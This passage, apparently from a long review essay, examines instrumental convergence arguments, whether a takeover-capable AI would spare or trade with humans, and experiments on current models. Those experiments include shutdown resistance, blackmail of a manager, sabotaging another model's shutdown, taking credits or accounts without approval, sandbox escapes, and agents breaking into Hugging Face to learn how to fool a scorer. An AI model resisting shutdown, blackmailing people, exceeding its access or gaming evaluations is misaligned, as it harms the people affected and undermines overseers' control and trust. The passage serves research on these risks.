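Gallow and Tarsney agree that most agents with randomly chosen preferences would favor keeping their options open. They differ mainly on whether an agent may care how an outcome comes about. Tarsney's agent ranks only final outcomes, so it never objects to the steps that give it power, while Gallow's agent, Sia, ranks whole histories and may dislike those steps.

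Suppose an agent can accept an equal chance of three outcomes, or take control and pick one. Under Tarsney's assumptions, any agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes takes control. Gallow treats getting an outcome by luck and getting it by taking control as different worlds, so the agent has six worlds to value. If how much an agent likes each world is drawn at random from the same bell curve, about 81% of agents take control. The other 19% prefer the gamble to any of the three worlds in which they take control.

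So when gaining control is certain and has no drawbacks, random desires strongly favour it even in Gallow's model. The two models differ more when gaining power involves time, effort or risk. People sometimes reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires.

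Tarsney accepts that an agent might simply dislike seeking power, in which case no goal would be absolutely convergent. He thinks weaker forms of convergence could still hold, because an agent with random goals is as likely to like power as to dislike it. This argument is reasonable for random agents, but developers can train an AI to avoid seeking power.

He does not claim that real AI systems will have random goals, and he does not defend the orthogonality thesis or the claim that alignment is very difficult. He allows that future systems might avoid power or use it well, but adds that a 50% chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

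### Doing without random goals

Thorstad takes Gallow's results as evidence that minimal assumptions can't support a worrying conclusion. He thinks defenders of the argument need to say more about how an AI is built, what it can learn and how people train it. Turner, whose theorems also count goals, now makes a similar point in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* (January 2026). He rejects the idea that convergence is purely a fact about which plans work, and argues that anyone predicting that an AI will do harm must make a claim about how it chooses between plans.

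Gallow finds the bias towards keeping one's desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but even this is in dispute. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so is not failing to pursue a goal it has. Gallow's model gives a different answer because Sia decides using the desires she has before any change.

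In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to derive an incentive without assuming any distribution over goals. An AI whose task takes time, like Russell's coffee robot, can expect to achieve less if people are more inclined to stop it. It would therefore gain if people became less likely to intervene, whatever its task.

Clark's argument avoids Gallow's objection by starting from goals that require the AI to keep working, as many jobs people give AI systems do. But Clark also assumes that the AI is sure of its goal and sees no benefit in being corrected. If it expected people to catch its mistakes, it might do better with them watching. Clark calls the claim "nearly analytic" given its conditions, meaning almost true by definition. He accepts that the size of the incentive is an open question. An AI might find it easier to comply with people, or to make itself indispensable to them, than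 to remove them.

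## What an indifferent system would take, and whether it would spare people or trade with them

An AI that gave human welfare no weight could kill people by using their bodies as material, by ruining their habitat, or by removing them as possible rivals. Of the three, using their bodies would benefit it least, though that is what Yudkowsky's line about atoms brings to mind.

### Bodies, habitat and rivals

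About 8.3 billion people are alive. At an average of 50 kilograms each, children included, they weigh roughly 415 billion kilograms and would fit into a cube 750 metres on a side. The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so people account for about one part in 14 trillion of its mass. Human bodies are mostly water and carbon, and an AI that needed either could get far more from the oceans and from limestone.

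Living things also hold chemical energy. In *But why would the AI kill us*, Soares guesses from memory that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to that area in a day. If that were true of the whole planet, burning everything alive would yield about as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun in ten days, an amount the Sun gives off in about 0.0004 seconds.

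Soares answers that a completely indifferent AI can take both the Sun and the biosphere, and that it will take the biosphere if doing so yields more energy than it uses. His logic is sound, but the gain is so small that almost any reason to leave people alone would outweigh it.

The things people need to live are worth much more than the matter in their bodies. The Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and is about 150 million kilometres from the Sun, so it catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that wanted all the light would probably build a shell of collectors around the Sun, known as a Dyson sphere. The Sun would also be valuable as matter. *On Eating the Sun* points out that it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of the Earth. Collecting all the Sun's light or taking the Sun apart for its matter would freeze the Earth.

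Heat might kill people long before that. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat, and the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts from the Sun. If machines on the ground released another 120,000 terawatts, for example from nuclear fusion, the average temperature would rise by roughly 50 °C. That is 6,000 times as much power as people use now, but an industry that doubled every year would reach it in thirteen years.

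Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback, wrote in a reply to Soares's post that he considers the side effects of rapid industrial growth more important and more plausible than a Dyson sphere.

An AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival. Soares argues that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which might threaten the first even if the people themselves did not. He thinks killing them would be easier than watching them all closely enough to prevent this. Carl Shulman disagreed in the same discussion. He wrote that several superintelligent guards for each person would not need much power compared with a human body, so the power required would be trivial for an AI with a solar system's resources.

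An AI that had already won could use Shulman's guards. One that was still fighting for control might not have guards to spare, and might kill people because it had no gentler way to stop them. The danger from rivalry is therefore greatest while an AI is fairly weak, while the danger to the human habitat grows as the AI gets stronger and its industry expands. The argument for extinction depends on these two dangers, so it would be almost as strong if human bodies were worthless as raw material.

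### A little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky replies to some people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. They say a superintelligence would leave the Earth alone because the planet catches so little of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares the AI to the French businessman Bernard Arnault, who had a fortune of about $170 billion. The Earth's share of the Sun's light is equivalent to $77.18 of that fortune. Arnault won't give a stranger $77.18 just because he can easily afford it.

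Yudkowsky later explained that he was not calling Arnault mean. Whether Arnault spends $77 on a biscuit depends almost entirely on whether he wants it and hardly at all on how rich he is. Similarly, an AI that cared about people would not need a large solar system to look after them. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts, less than 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

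This is a good answer to anyone who argues only from the size of the solar system. But it assumes that some AI will want all the sunlight, and a less ambitious one might be content with a few gigawatts. Yudkowsky expects the ambitious kind mainly for commercial reasons. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another.

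Companies want systems that can cure cancer, and training a system on harder and harder problems makes it more persistent. Yudkowsky gives the example of OpenAI's o1 model. During a hacking test, its target computer failed to start, so o1 found another way into the testing system, started a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. He adds that even a lazy AI might build a tireless one, because that could take the least effort.

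An AI can persist at a task without wanting unlimited resources, and o1 needed nothing more once it had the answer. But Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that people would be in danger even if most AIs had modest goals. If several AIs held power and only some of them wanted rapid industrial growth, the growth would happen anyway unless the others made a deal with them or fought them.

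### What it would cost to spare people

Christiano thinks Soares focuses on the wrong question. He accepts that an AI that didn't care about people at all might well kill them. But sparing them would take so few resources that he thinks the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about them even slightly. In his view, neither Soares nor Yudkowsky has given a good argument that it wouldn't.

Christiano estimates that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from avoiding delay. The universe is expanding, so distant galaxies keep moving out of reach, and an AI that starts later will reach slightly fewer of them. He guesses that keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by about a month. For comparison, a trillionth of the world economy's annual output of roughly $100 trillion is $100. Humanity would happily spend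 more than that each year on preserving the environment, or on respecting gods that most people are fairly sure don't exist.

Christiano still thinks an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He considers each of three other causes more likely than indifference: war between AIs, in which a few days' delay could decide the winner; a weak AI killing people during its takeover; and an AI with some other preference that conflicts with human survival, such as wanting to turn the Earth in particular into a data centre.

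Greenblatt reaches a similar total by different reasoning. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, and he puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. He attributes 15 percentage points of that 25% to industrial growth, about 5 to the takeover itself, and about 4 to an AI that actively wants people dead or drastically changed. He describes his notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

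His estimate for industrial growth is fairly low because he thinks an AI would probably (85%) have at least a slight motive to keep people alive. He sees about a one in five chance that a slight motive would not be enough. The AI might be in such a hurry that a month's delay mattered a lot to it, or it might be racing other AIs that had no such motive. It might also neglect to act on so small a concern, as people and organisations often do.

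A slight motive to spare people may not protect anyone, even if the AI acts on it consistently. One reader of Greenblatt's notes imagined an AI that loses one point for every person it kills and gains 1,000 points for every star it can use as it likes. If it killed eight billion people, it would lose eight billion points, as many as it could gain from eight million stars, so it would give up the solar system to avoid killing them. But billions of galaxies are within reach, and a billionth of them is still several galaxies, each with perhaps a hundred billion stars. One such galaxy would be worth about 100 trillion points to the AI, so it would let everyone die rather than give one up.

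Concern can also take the form of a share of one's resources. A woman who gives a tenth of her income to her church gives more as she gets richer. But if she would pay at most £50 to save the tree in her garden, she will cut it down when a developer offers her £1 million for the plot. Christiano's and Greenblatt's case is strong if an AI's concern for people is a share of its resources, like the tithe, and much weaker if it has a fixed limit, like her concern for the tree. People have both kinds of concern, and nobody knows which kind training would produce.

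### Concern for the wrong thing

Soares accepts that an AI might well care a tiny bit about something like humans. He doubts that this would keep actual humans alive, because the AI might prefer an improved copy. He compares such an AI to people who want to preserve nature but also to end the suffering of wild animals. They might change nature so much that the animals, if they could judge, would not recognise what had survived.

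The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises a similar problem about human ethics in his essay "Being nicer than Clippy" (Clippy is a nickname for the paperclip maximizer). Classical utilitarianism holds that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. Carlsmith points out that a pure utilitarian with enough power would kill everyone too. It might care enormously about happiness and still have no reason to keep any particular person alive, because human bodies are an inefficient way to produce happiness. It would convert them into hedonium, the philosophers' term for whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per atom.

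The same applies to beauty, knowledge or fun. People are unlikely to be the best possible arrangement of matter for any of them, so an agent that cares only about filling the universe with the best arrangement will replace them. Carlsmith thinks niceness is what protects people, by which he means giving weight to what others want because they want it. He mentions an interview in which Yudkowsky asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer belonging to very slow aliens whose society he disliked. They agreed that Fridman would not slaughter the aliens to escape, even if he could.

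Carlsmith also imagines neighbours who love paperclips. They obey the law, are kind to everyone and spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. A liberal society would leave them alone, although a strict utilitarian might object that the garages could be used in ways that produce more happiness. The example separates what an AI likes to make from whether it would kill for the material. Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent cared about the bits in the people's region, but this was the wrong sort of concern because it didn't stop the agent from ruining the people's pattern.

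A little niceness would therefore help people more than a strong desire to make them happy. Yudkowsky thinks niceness is peculiar to humans, or at least to evolved creatures, and will not appear in AIs by default. Christiano replies that preferences form in messy ways, and that there are many ways a mind could come to care slightly about the civilization that created it. Modern AI systems learn from human writing, which is full of people respecting one another's wishes, and this seems to support Christiano's view. But Soares would still ask whether an AI's habit of respecting people's wishes would survive as it became far more capable, and no experiment has tested that on a superintelligence.

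### Payment from elsewhere

Some researchers think an AI with no concern for people might spare them in return for payment, perhaps from aliens it meets later. Soares and Greenblatt both take seriously the possibility that an AI would store copies of human brains to sell to aliens, though Soares says most people would call this death.

The most detailed proposal is David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024). If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and settles much of the universe, it could run many simulations of worlds like ours that are about to build their first powerful AI. If a simulated AI takes over but leaves the people in its world free and unharmed, the simulators reward it with ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, the simulators stop it, and the most it can get is a computer to run on.

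An AI that takes over the real world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. By sparing people, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if its world is simulated. If p is the probability it assigns to being in such a simulation, it expects to gain by sparing people when 10p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 1/11 (about 9%). Matolcsi wants the AI to change its own code so that it can never harm the people on Earth, and to do this before it becomes clever enough to tell whether its world is simulated.

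Lucius Bushnaq objected that an AI that wins can run simulations too, and use them to make its younger self confident that killing people is safe. Matolcsi answered that the AI would also have to outbid humanity's rewards, which might take a lot of resources. Wei Dai, who has written a lot about decision theory, pointed out that nobody alive can bind their descendants to keep such a promise. He compared it to a child's vow to spend all his money on comic books when he grows up.

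Soares doubted that humans would have enough to offer. Part of the proposal assumes that the universe keeps branching, so that humanity survives in some branches and dies in others. If survival requires 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, humanity survives in only about one branch in 4 × 10²², and the people there could not secure even one star for people in the other branches by trading everything they had. Matolcsi thinks the odds of survival are much better, especially if branches are counted from 200 years ago rather than from now.

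The scheme shows that an AI could have a selfish reason to spare people it doesn't care about. But it depends on what a future civilization chooses to trade for and on how a strange mind reasons about simulations. Greenblatt finds such arguments fairly plausible, but wrote in the discussion of Soares's post that it would be insane to depend on them.

### Trading with something that is better at everything

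An AI could also treat humans as a workforce, and economists have a well-known reason to think it would benefit from doing so. Under the principle of comparative advantage, usually credited to the nineteenth-century economist David Ricardo, two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything.

Suppose an AI and a group of people both need solar panels and cables. The AI makes a panel in 1 hour and a cable in 2. The people take 20 hours to make a panel and 10 to make a cable. The AI has 120 hours and the people have 300. Each side wants as many sets of one panel and one cable as it can get.

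For each cable it makes, the AI gives up two panels it could have made in the same time. The people give up only half a panel, so they should make only cables. They can produce 30 and swap 15 of them for 15 panels. The AI makes 60 panels and 30 cables.

| | Sets without trade | Sets with trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 40 | 45 |
| People | 10 | 15 |

Trade leaves both sides better off, even though the AI is twenty times as fast as people at panels and five times as fast at cables. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use this principle, comparative advantage, to argue that people may have something to sell for longer than many expect. An AI's time might become so valuable that it would rather pay people to do its less important work.

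The principle does not guarantee that people will earn enough to live on. An article on AI and comparative advantage published by Econlib, an economics website, notes that it guarantees both sides a gain but does not determine how they divide it. In the example, a person makes one cable in a ten-hour workday. The cable saves the AI 2 hours, so the AI will pay at most the value of 2 hours of its own time. Suppose the land that feeds this person for a day could instead power the AI for 1 hour. The worker can earn more than the value of that hour, and so can afford to eat.

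Now suppose the AI becomes ten times as fast at everything. It can make a cable in 0.2 hours, so a day of human work is worth at most 0.2 hours of its time. But the land that grows the worker's food could still power the AI for 1 hour, so the AI can outbid him for it. Comparative advantage has not changed, since the AI still gives up two panels to make a cable.

| AI's speed | Most it would pay for a day's work | Value to it of the land that feeds one worker for a day |
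|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 AI hours | 1 AI hour |
| Ten times as fast | 0.2 AI hours | 1 AI hour |

Feeding people from real farmland might be even less efficient. The world has roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland for each person. Solar panels on that land could produce an average of about 20 kilowatts, 200 times the power used by the body of the person it feeds.

If people owned the land, they could live very well on the rent. An hour of the AI's time now produces ten panels, more than a worker could make in two weeks of ten-hour days. But people would then depend on income from their property, which would protect them only if the AI respected their ownership or somebody could enforce it.

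Yudkowsky makes both objections with examples from history. Once there were cars, many horses were no longer worth the cost of their hay. Europeans who reached the Americas could have grown richer by trading peacefully with the people there, but the land was often worth more to them than the trade. The arithmetic of comparative advantage compares trading with leaving the other side alone, and omits the option of killing them and keeping everything.

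### Why people do not trade with ants

People who doubt that a superintelligence would trade with humans often say that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, replies in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that ants could do a lot of valuable work, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing other insects off crops and carrying glue into small cracks. People can't force ants to do this work. Force only lets them kill the ants and take their crumbs.

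She also estimates what it would cost to hire ants. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a colony of a million needs 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. She allows $5 to draw them away from foraging. Meat ants can strip a small animal's carcass at about 70 grams a day, which is probably more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria weigh. A colony could therefore clean the cafeteria floor for $5 a day, while a human cleaner costs around $35 an hour.

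Grace concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't talk to them. Even a very simple message would benefit both sides a lot. People could tell ants that they would get a plate of honey if they left the house and be killed if they stayed. An AI will be able to talk to people, so the comparison fails on the point that explains why people treat ants so poorly.

This is right about ants, but an AI's ability to talk to people removes only one obstacle to trade. Ants can do things that humans can't, and Grace accepts that at some point people may have no such skills to offer an AI, though she expects that they might still have niche uses for a while. People with no useful skills could still offer to keep out of the way, which would leave an AI better off than a fight would. But that offer is worth only as much as the trouble they could cause, so it would lose value as the AI grew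 stronger.

### Making peace pay

Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, propose changing the law to make trade with humans more attractive to an AI than conflict. They consider AI systems that are at least as capable as humans and have somewhat different goals, and they argue that current law pushes both sides towards war. An AI is the property of the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by only 40%, the company will want to switch it off and replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80%. The AI knows this and has a reason to strike first, which gives people another reason to do the same.

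They describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would prefer peace to war. The payoffs below are illustrative, and each pair lists the humans' score first.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans keep the peace | 5, 5 | 0, 8 |
| Humans attack | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the AI doesn't attack, humans get 8 by attacking and 5 by not attacking. If it attacks, they get 2 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. The AI faces the same payoffs, so both attack and each ends up with 2.

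Salib and Goldstein think that giving the AI a right not to be switched off would not keep the peace, partly because people could not credibly promise to honour the right as AI became more capable. The right would also help the AI roughly as much as it hurt its owners, leaving their combined total about the same. In the table, the two sides have 10 points between them when neither attacks, but each would need more than 8 to give up attacking, so no division of the 10 points would be enough. Threatening the AI with punishment would not work either, because an AI that already expects people to switch it off has little more to lose.

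They propose to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. An AI could then sell people a cancer drug, for example, in return for computing power for its own purposes. A contract not to destroy each other would be useless, since nobody would be left to sue if either side broke it. But courts can enforce small bargains, and billions of them would make peace more valuable to both sides. If trade adds 10 points to each side's score for peace, each gets 15 when both keep the peace and only 8 by attacking.

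With these payoffs, each side would attack only if it expected the other to. For the rights to prevent war, then, each side would also have to trust the other not to attack. Salib and Goldstein do not call the rights a complete solution. They also discuss the risk that AIs would use their new wealth to gain power, though they think this risk is smaller than it looks.

Whether an AI would attack people or trade with them depends largely on how strong it is. If it were certain of winning, could take everything people own, and could do their work better itself, attacking might be worth 20 points to it while trade added only 1. With the near-absolute power that Tarsney describes, it would also not need courts to protect its property. Salib and Goldstein point out that an AI with money and contracts has something to lose, so the law could punish it for fraud or violence. But the law can do this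 only while someone is strong enough to enforce the penalty.

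## What experiments on current AI systems show

Researchers can check whether today's AI systems already pursue some of the sub-goals that Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, although nobody can test the argument on a superintelligence. Most of these experiments use language models as agents, meaning that software lets the model run commands, open files or send emails. The researchers give the agent a task, put an obstacle in its way, and record whether it breaks a rule to get past.

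### Resisting shutdown

The best-known experiment resembles Russell's coffee robot. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, asked leading models to solve a series of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a script that shut it down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) gives the results for thirteen models. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

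This is not very surprising, because the instructions told the models to solve the problems and gave them no reason to prefer shutdown. Palisade therefore tried telling them to comply with shutdown requests. With that instruction, GPT-5 never resisted and o3 resisted 2% of the time, but Grok 4 still resisted 72% of the time. That fell to 67% when the instruction told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". In another comparison, however, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% with stricter wording, according to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*. Palisade accepted that ambiguous instructions might be part of the cause but did not think they could explain all of the resistance.

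A team at Google DeepMind thought ambiguous instructions explained most of the resistance to shutdown. It built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning the model wrote before it acted. That reasoning often seemed to show confusion about whether the maths or the shutdown mattered more, and sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was the real puzzle. The team then varied the instructions and ran each version 1,000 times.

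| What the instructions said | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown may come, and you must allow it | 84% |
| Allowing shutdown matters more than any other instruction | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace you | 100% |
| Shut down after you have finished the task | 100% |

The team counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a quick look at some files, so the first figure does not mean that Gemini sabotaged the shutdown 93% of the time. Under the clarified instructions, OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run, with 500 runs of each version.

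A model that wanted to survive for its own sake should have resisted most when a newer model was about to replace it, so these results count against a survival instinct. They count much less against instrumental convergence, because Gemini resisted only when it still had maths to do, as Bostrom's account would predict. One clear sentence could override whatever reason these models had to resist, but an instruction that outranks the maths gives a model a reason to comply even if it sees staying on as useful.

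Thorstad accepts that some future systems will probably resist shutdown in some situations. He doubts that they would do so when continuing would cause a catastrophe, since nothing in Palisade's task could hurt anyone. He also warns against drawing broad conclusions from a single task, and points out that most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4. That is fair for the clarified instructions, but without them the three most capable models all resisted nearly every time.

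### Blackmail and loyalty to other machines

Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" tests, also from 2025, had much higher stakes. The researchers placed 16 leading models in fictional companies, where they could read and send emails. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the models had harmless business goals that sometimes conflicted with the company's plans. In the best-known scenario, as in the later blackmail test on Claude models, the manager in charge of shutting the model down is having an affair. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, reported that top systems from several companies often resorted to blackmail.

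Anthropic also tried versions in which the model had no explicit goal and its replacement would have the same priorities. Most models still blackmailed the manager, which is hard to explain as an attempt to finish a task. Some models wrote that self-preservation was critical, while others did not believe the description of the replacement. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of a wish to survive, bad reasoning about the company's interests and distrust of the setup.

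The main objection to these experiments is that the scenarios left the models few options besides blackmail. In a thriller, blackmail is the obvious next event after a secret affair, a deadline and an email account, and a model trained on human stories may have just continued the plot. The high rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in an ordinary office. Still, removing the easier options is a reasonable way to test whether a model will accept failure rather than do wrong, and many models chose blackmail when they could have accepted the shutdown.

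Imitation seems to explain some later results even better. Researchers at two University of California campuses found that models would sabotage the shutdown of other AI models. In one experiment, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a model it had previously worked well with, according to Fortune (2026). Saving another model does not obviously help a model with its own task, so instrumental convergence gives little reason to expect this. The researchers suggest that models may be copying human data, in which people protect their loved ones and even strangers, according to a second Fortune article (2026). If models can learn from such data to protect others, they could also learn from it to protect themselves.

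The wording of the prompt matters here too. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that sabotage for self-preservation nearly disappeared when prompts did not stress the importance of the model's goal. They added that businesses almost never use such language. Dawn Song, one of the California researchers, replied that her team's prompts had not used it either.

### Taking money and computing power

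Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to avoid these problems by testing agents on ordinary office work. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut that the prompt never mentions. In one, a cloud service is about to slow down because its budget has run short. The agent can cut costs and request more money, or it can take credits from another team without the finance department's required approval. In other tasks, the shortcut is to use an account with more computing power than the agent's own, or to disable the controls that are about to end a training run.

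The researchers tested ten models on seven tasks, each in eight versions, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 1,680 runs. The models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The published rates give these counts for each version.

| Version of the tasks | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
|---|---|
| The rules forbid the shortcut | 4 |
| Forbidden, and someone is watching | 6 |
| The rules are vague | 14 |
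| Forbidden, but success is critical | 4 |
| Forbidden, critical, and framed in existential terms | 3 |
| Allowed and useful | 17 |
| Allowed but useless | 1 |
| Forbidden, but the official procedure cannot work | 37 |

The two versions that allowed the shortcut are the most relevant to instrumental convergence. Models took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it did not, so they were not simply taking any shortcut they found. Telling them that the task was critical made no difference, which is hard to explain if they were role-playing a dramatic story. The most important factor was whether they could succeed without the shortcut.

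But models in the same situation behaved very differently. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. In the budget task, GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, was still 500 credits short after making all the permitted savings, and took exactly 500 from another team. GPT-5.5 had the same shortfall, but reported it and left the task unfinished. A model that can identify a useful resource will therefore not necessarily take it. Thorstad made a similar argument about money and bank robbery.

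The models had usually seen the rules they broke. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues examined 83 cases in which the record clearly showed that a model took a shortcut to complete its task. In 69 of them, the model had first opened the policy or another document that set out the limits, and in 74 it had tried the official procedure. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, they took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official procedure could not work. This fell to 4 when they were reminded of the policy, and also to 4 when they had an official way to report that they were stuck. The researchers found no direct evidence that any model was planning strategically against its users. GLM-5.1 stopped once it had taken what it needed, whereas the argument about raw material concerns a system that keeps taking more.

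### Leaving the sandbox

Anthropic has studied access to files and networks in a similar way. Developers usually run agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes tests in which agents did routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, and something outside the sandbox would help them finish. Recent Claude models reached outside in a fifth to a third of cases, though they went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. Simple measures, such as describing the sandbox and its rules, made models up to 96% less likely to reach outside.

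Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic also found Claude Mythos 5.2 less prone to escape its sandbox in controlled tests. The model is better at finding software flaws, so the drop in escapes does not seem to come from a loss of ability, and a more capable model can evidently be less inclined to take access it does not have.

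### Does training strengthen these tendencies?

If getting resources helps with most tasks, training a model to succeed at tasks might make it more likely to seek them. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3, a model whose developers have published copies from many stages of training. The last stage was reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and coding problems. The researchers gave 16 versions of the model the same 76 questions, on subjects such as evading shutdown, making copies of itself and hiding unwanted behaviour. Another AI model judged whether each answer contained instrumental reasoning of the kind Bostrom describes.

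The share of such answers was 25% before the last two stages of training. It rose to 46% early in reinforcement learning and then fell to 12% by the end. In a larger version of the model, which the researchers tested only before and after these stages, the share fell from 36% to 22%.

The peak is the least reliable part of this result, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the answers from the peak, compared with 88% of the final ones. The study also measured the model's written answers rather than its actions. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any training for success steadily strengthens these tendencies. Short problems with checkable answers may give a model little use for extra resources, so training agents on jobs that last for days could have a different effect.

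### Attacks on real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR and Redwood Research.

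In OpenAI's early account, reported by The Decoder, the agents aimed to steal solutions to the test. METR and Redwood found that they mainly aimed to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The test's creators estimate that about 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat and soon found one that would have given them full marks. They didn't use it because they expected the scorer to read the record of their actions, a check that OpenAI had not included.

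This looks quite like instrumental convergence. Agents working on many different programs sought the same information and access because it would help all of them. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that some agents joined to get shared infrastructure or credentials, though the most common reason was to learn about the scorer. Agents joined even though they recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

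Other details fit less well. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful for the group, which is odd behaviour for an agent that cares only about its own goal. The investigators describe a general inclination to help other agents, and one OpenAI researcher pointed out that training had sometimes taught them to collaborate. The agents' goals also varied little, since every agent was trying to get a passing score. The investigators also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read roughly 1,300 very long records.

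Claude models have also caused harm that extended beyond a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute had Claude Mythos 5 try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, it acted outside the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

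Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained access to other organizations' computer systems. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected it to the real internet, so Claude may have believed that nobody would be affected. Anthropic later searched about 481 million records from its tests and training and found no other incident as severe, although most of the agents in those records may have had no chance to cause one.

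In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic itself attributed the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The second fault is close to what Omohundro feared from his chess robot. As is standard in such tests, however, the company had switched off the safeguards that normally limit Claude's use for hacking.

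### Plans, habits and imitation

Suppose an AI agent uses a colleague's password to finish a report. It may have worked out that the password would help. It may be trying every available option without much thought, because doing so tended to raise its score in training. Or it may be imitating what a desperate employee in a novel would do. An experiment that records only the use of the password can't distinguish between these explanations.

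Comparing different versions of a task can help explain why models behaved as they did. The office experiment supports planning as the explanation, because models almost never took a shortcut that served no purpose. Imitation is more plausible for the blackmail scenarios, and it is the best available explanation for why models protect other models. Learned reward-seeking is a strong candidate for the Hugging Face attack, since the agents put so much effort into an imaginary scorer. That explanation only partly conflicts with the instrumental account, because if training gave an agent the final goal of getting a high score, breaking into computers for information about the scorer is an instrumental goal.

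The results give some support to what Thorstad calls Goal Pursuit, because some agents seek access and resources that would help them, even against instructions. But his claim covers a wide range of final goals, and most of these agents were working on a user's task or had a test to pass. A better experiment would train models to have quite different goals, then check whether they still sought the same resources, and whether they sought more of them than any one task required. METR has called on companies to investigate which motives caused incidents like these and how training produced them.

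None of this tests Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The victims were a fictional manager, a fictional team with some spare credits, and real organizations with weak security. The real organizations suffered serious harm, but no experiment or incident shows an AI pursuing a goal at the expense of humanity as a whole. People who accept the argument would not expect to see that yet, because the fourth link requires a far more powerful system. They also can't count today's incidents as evidence for the whole chain.

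### When a model suspects a test

Low rates of misbehaviour are reassuring only if models behave the same way when they don't suspect a test. Suppose a model takes outside credentials 30% of the time when it believes the work is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in nine scenarios out of ten, researchers will measure a rate of 3%. A model that takes credentials 3% of the time, whether or not it suspects a test, could produce the same result.

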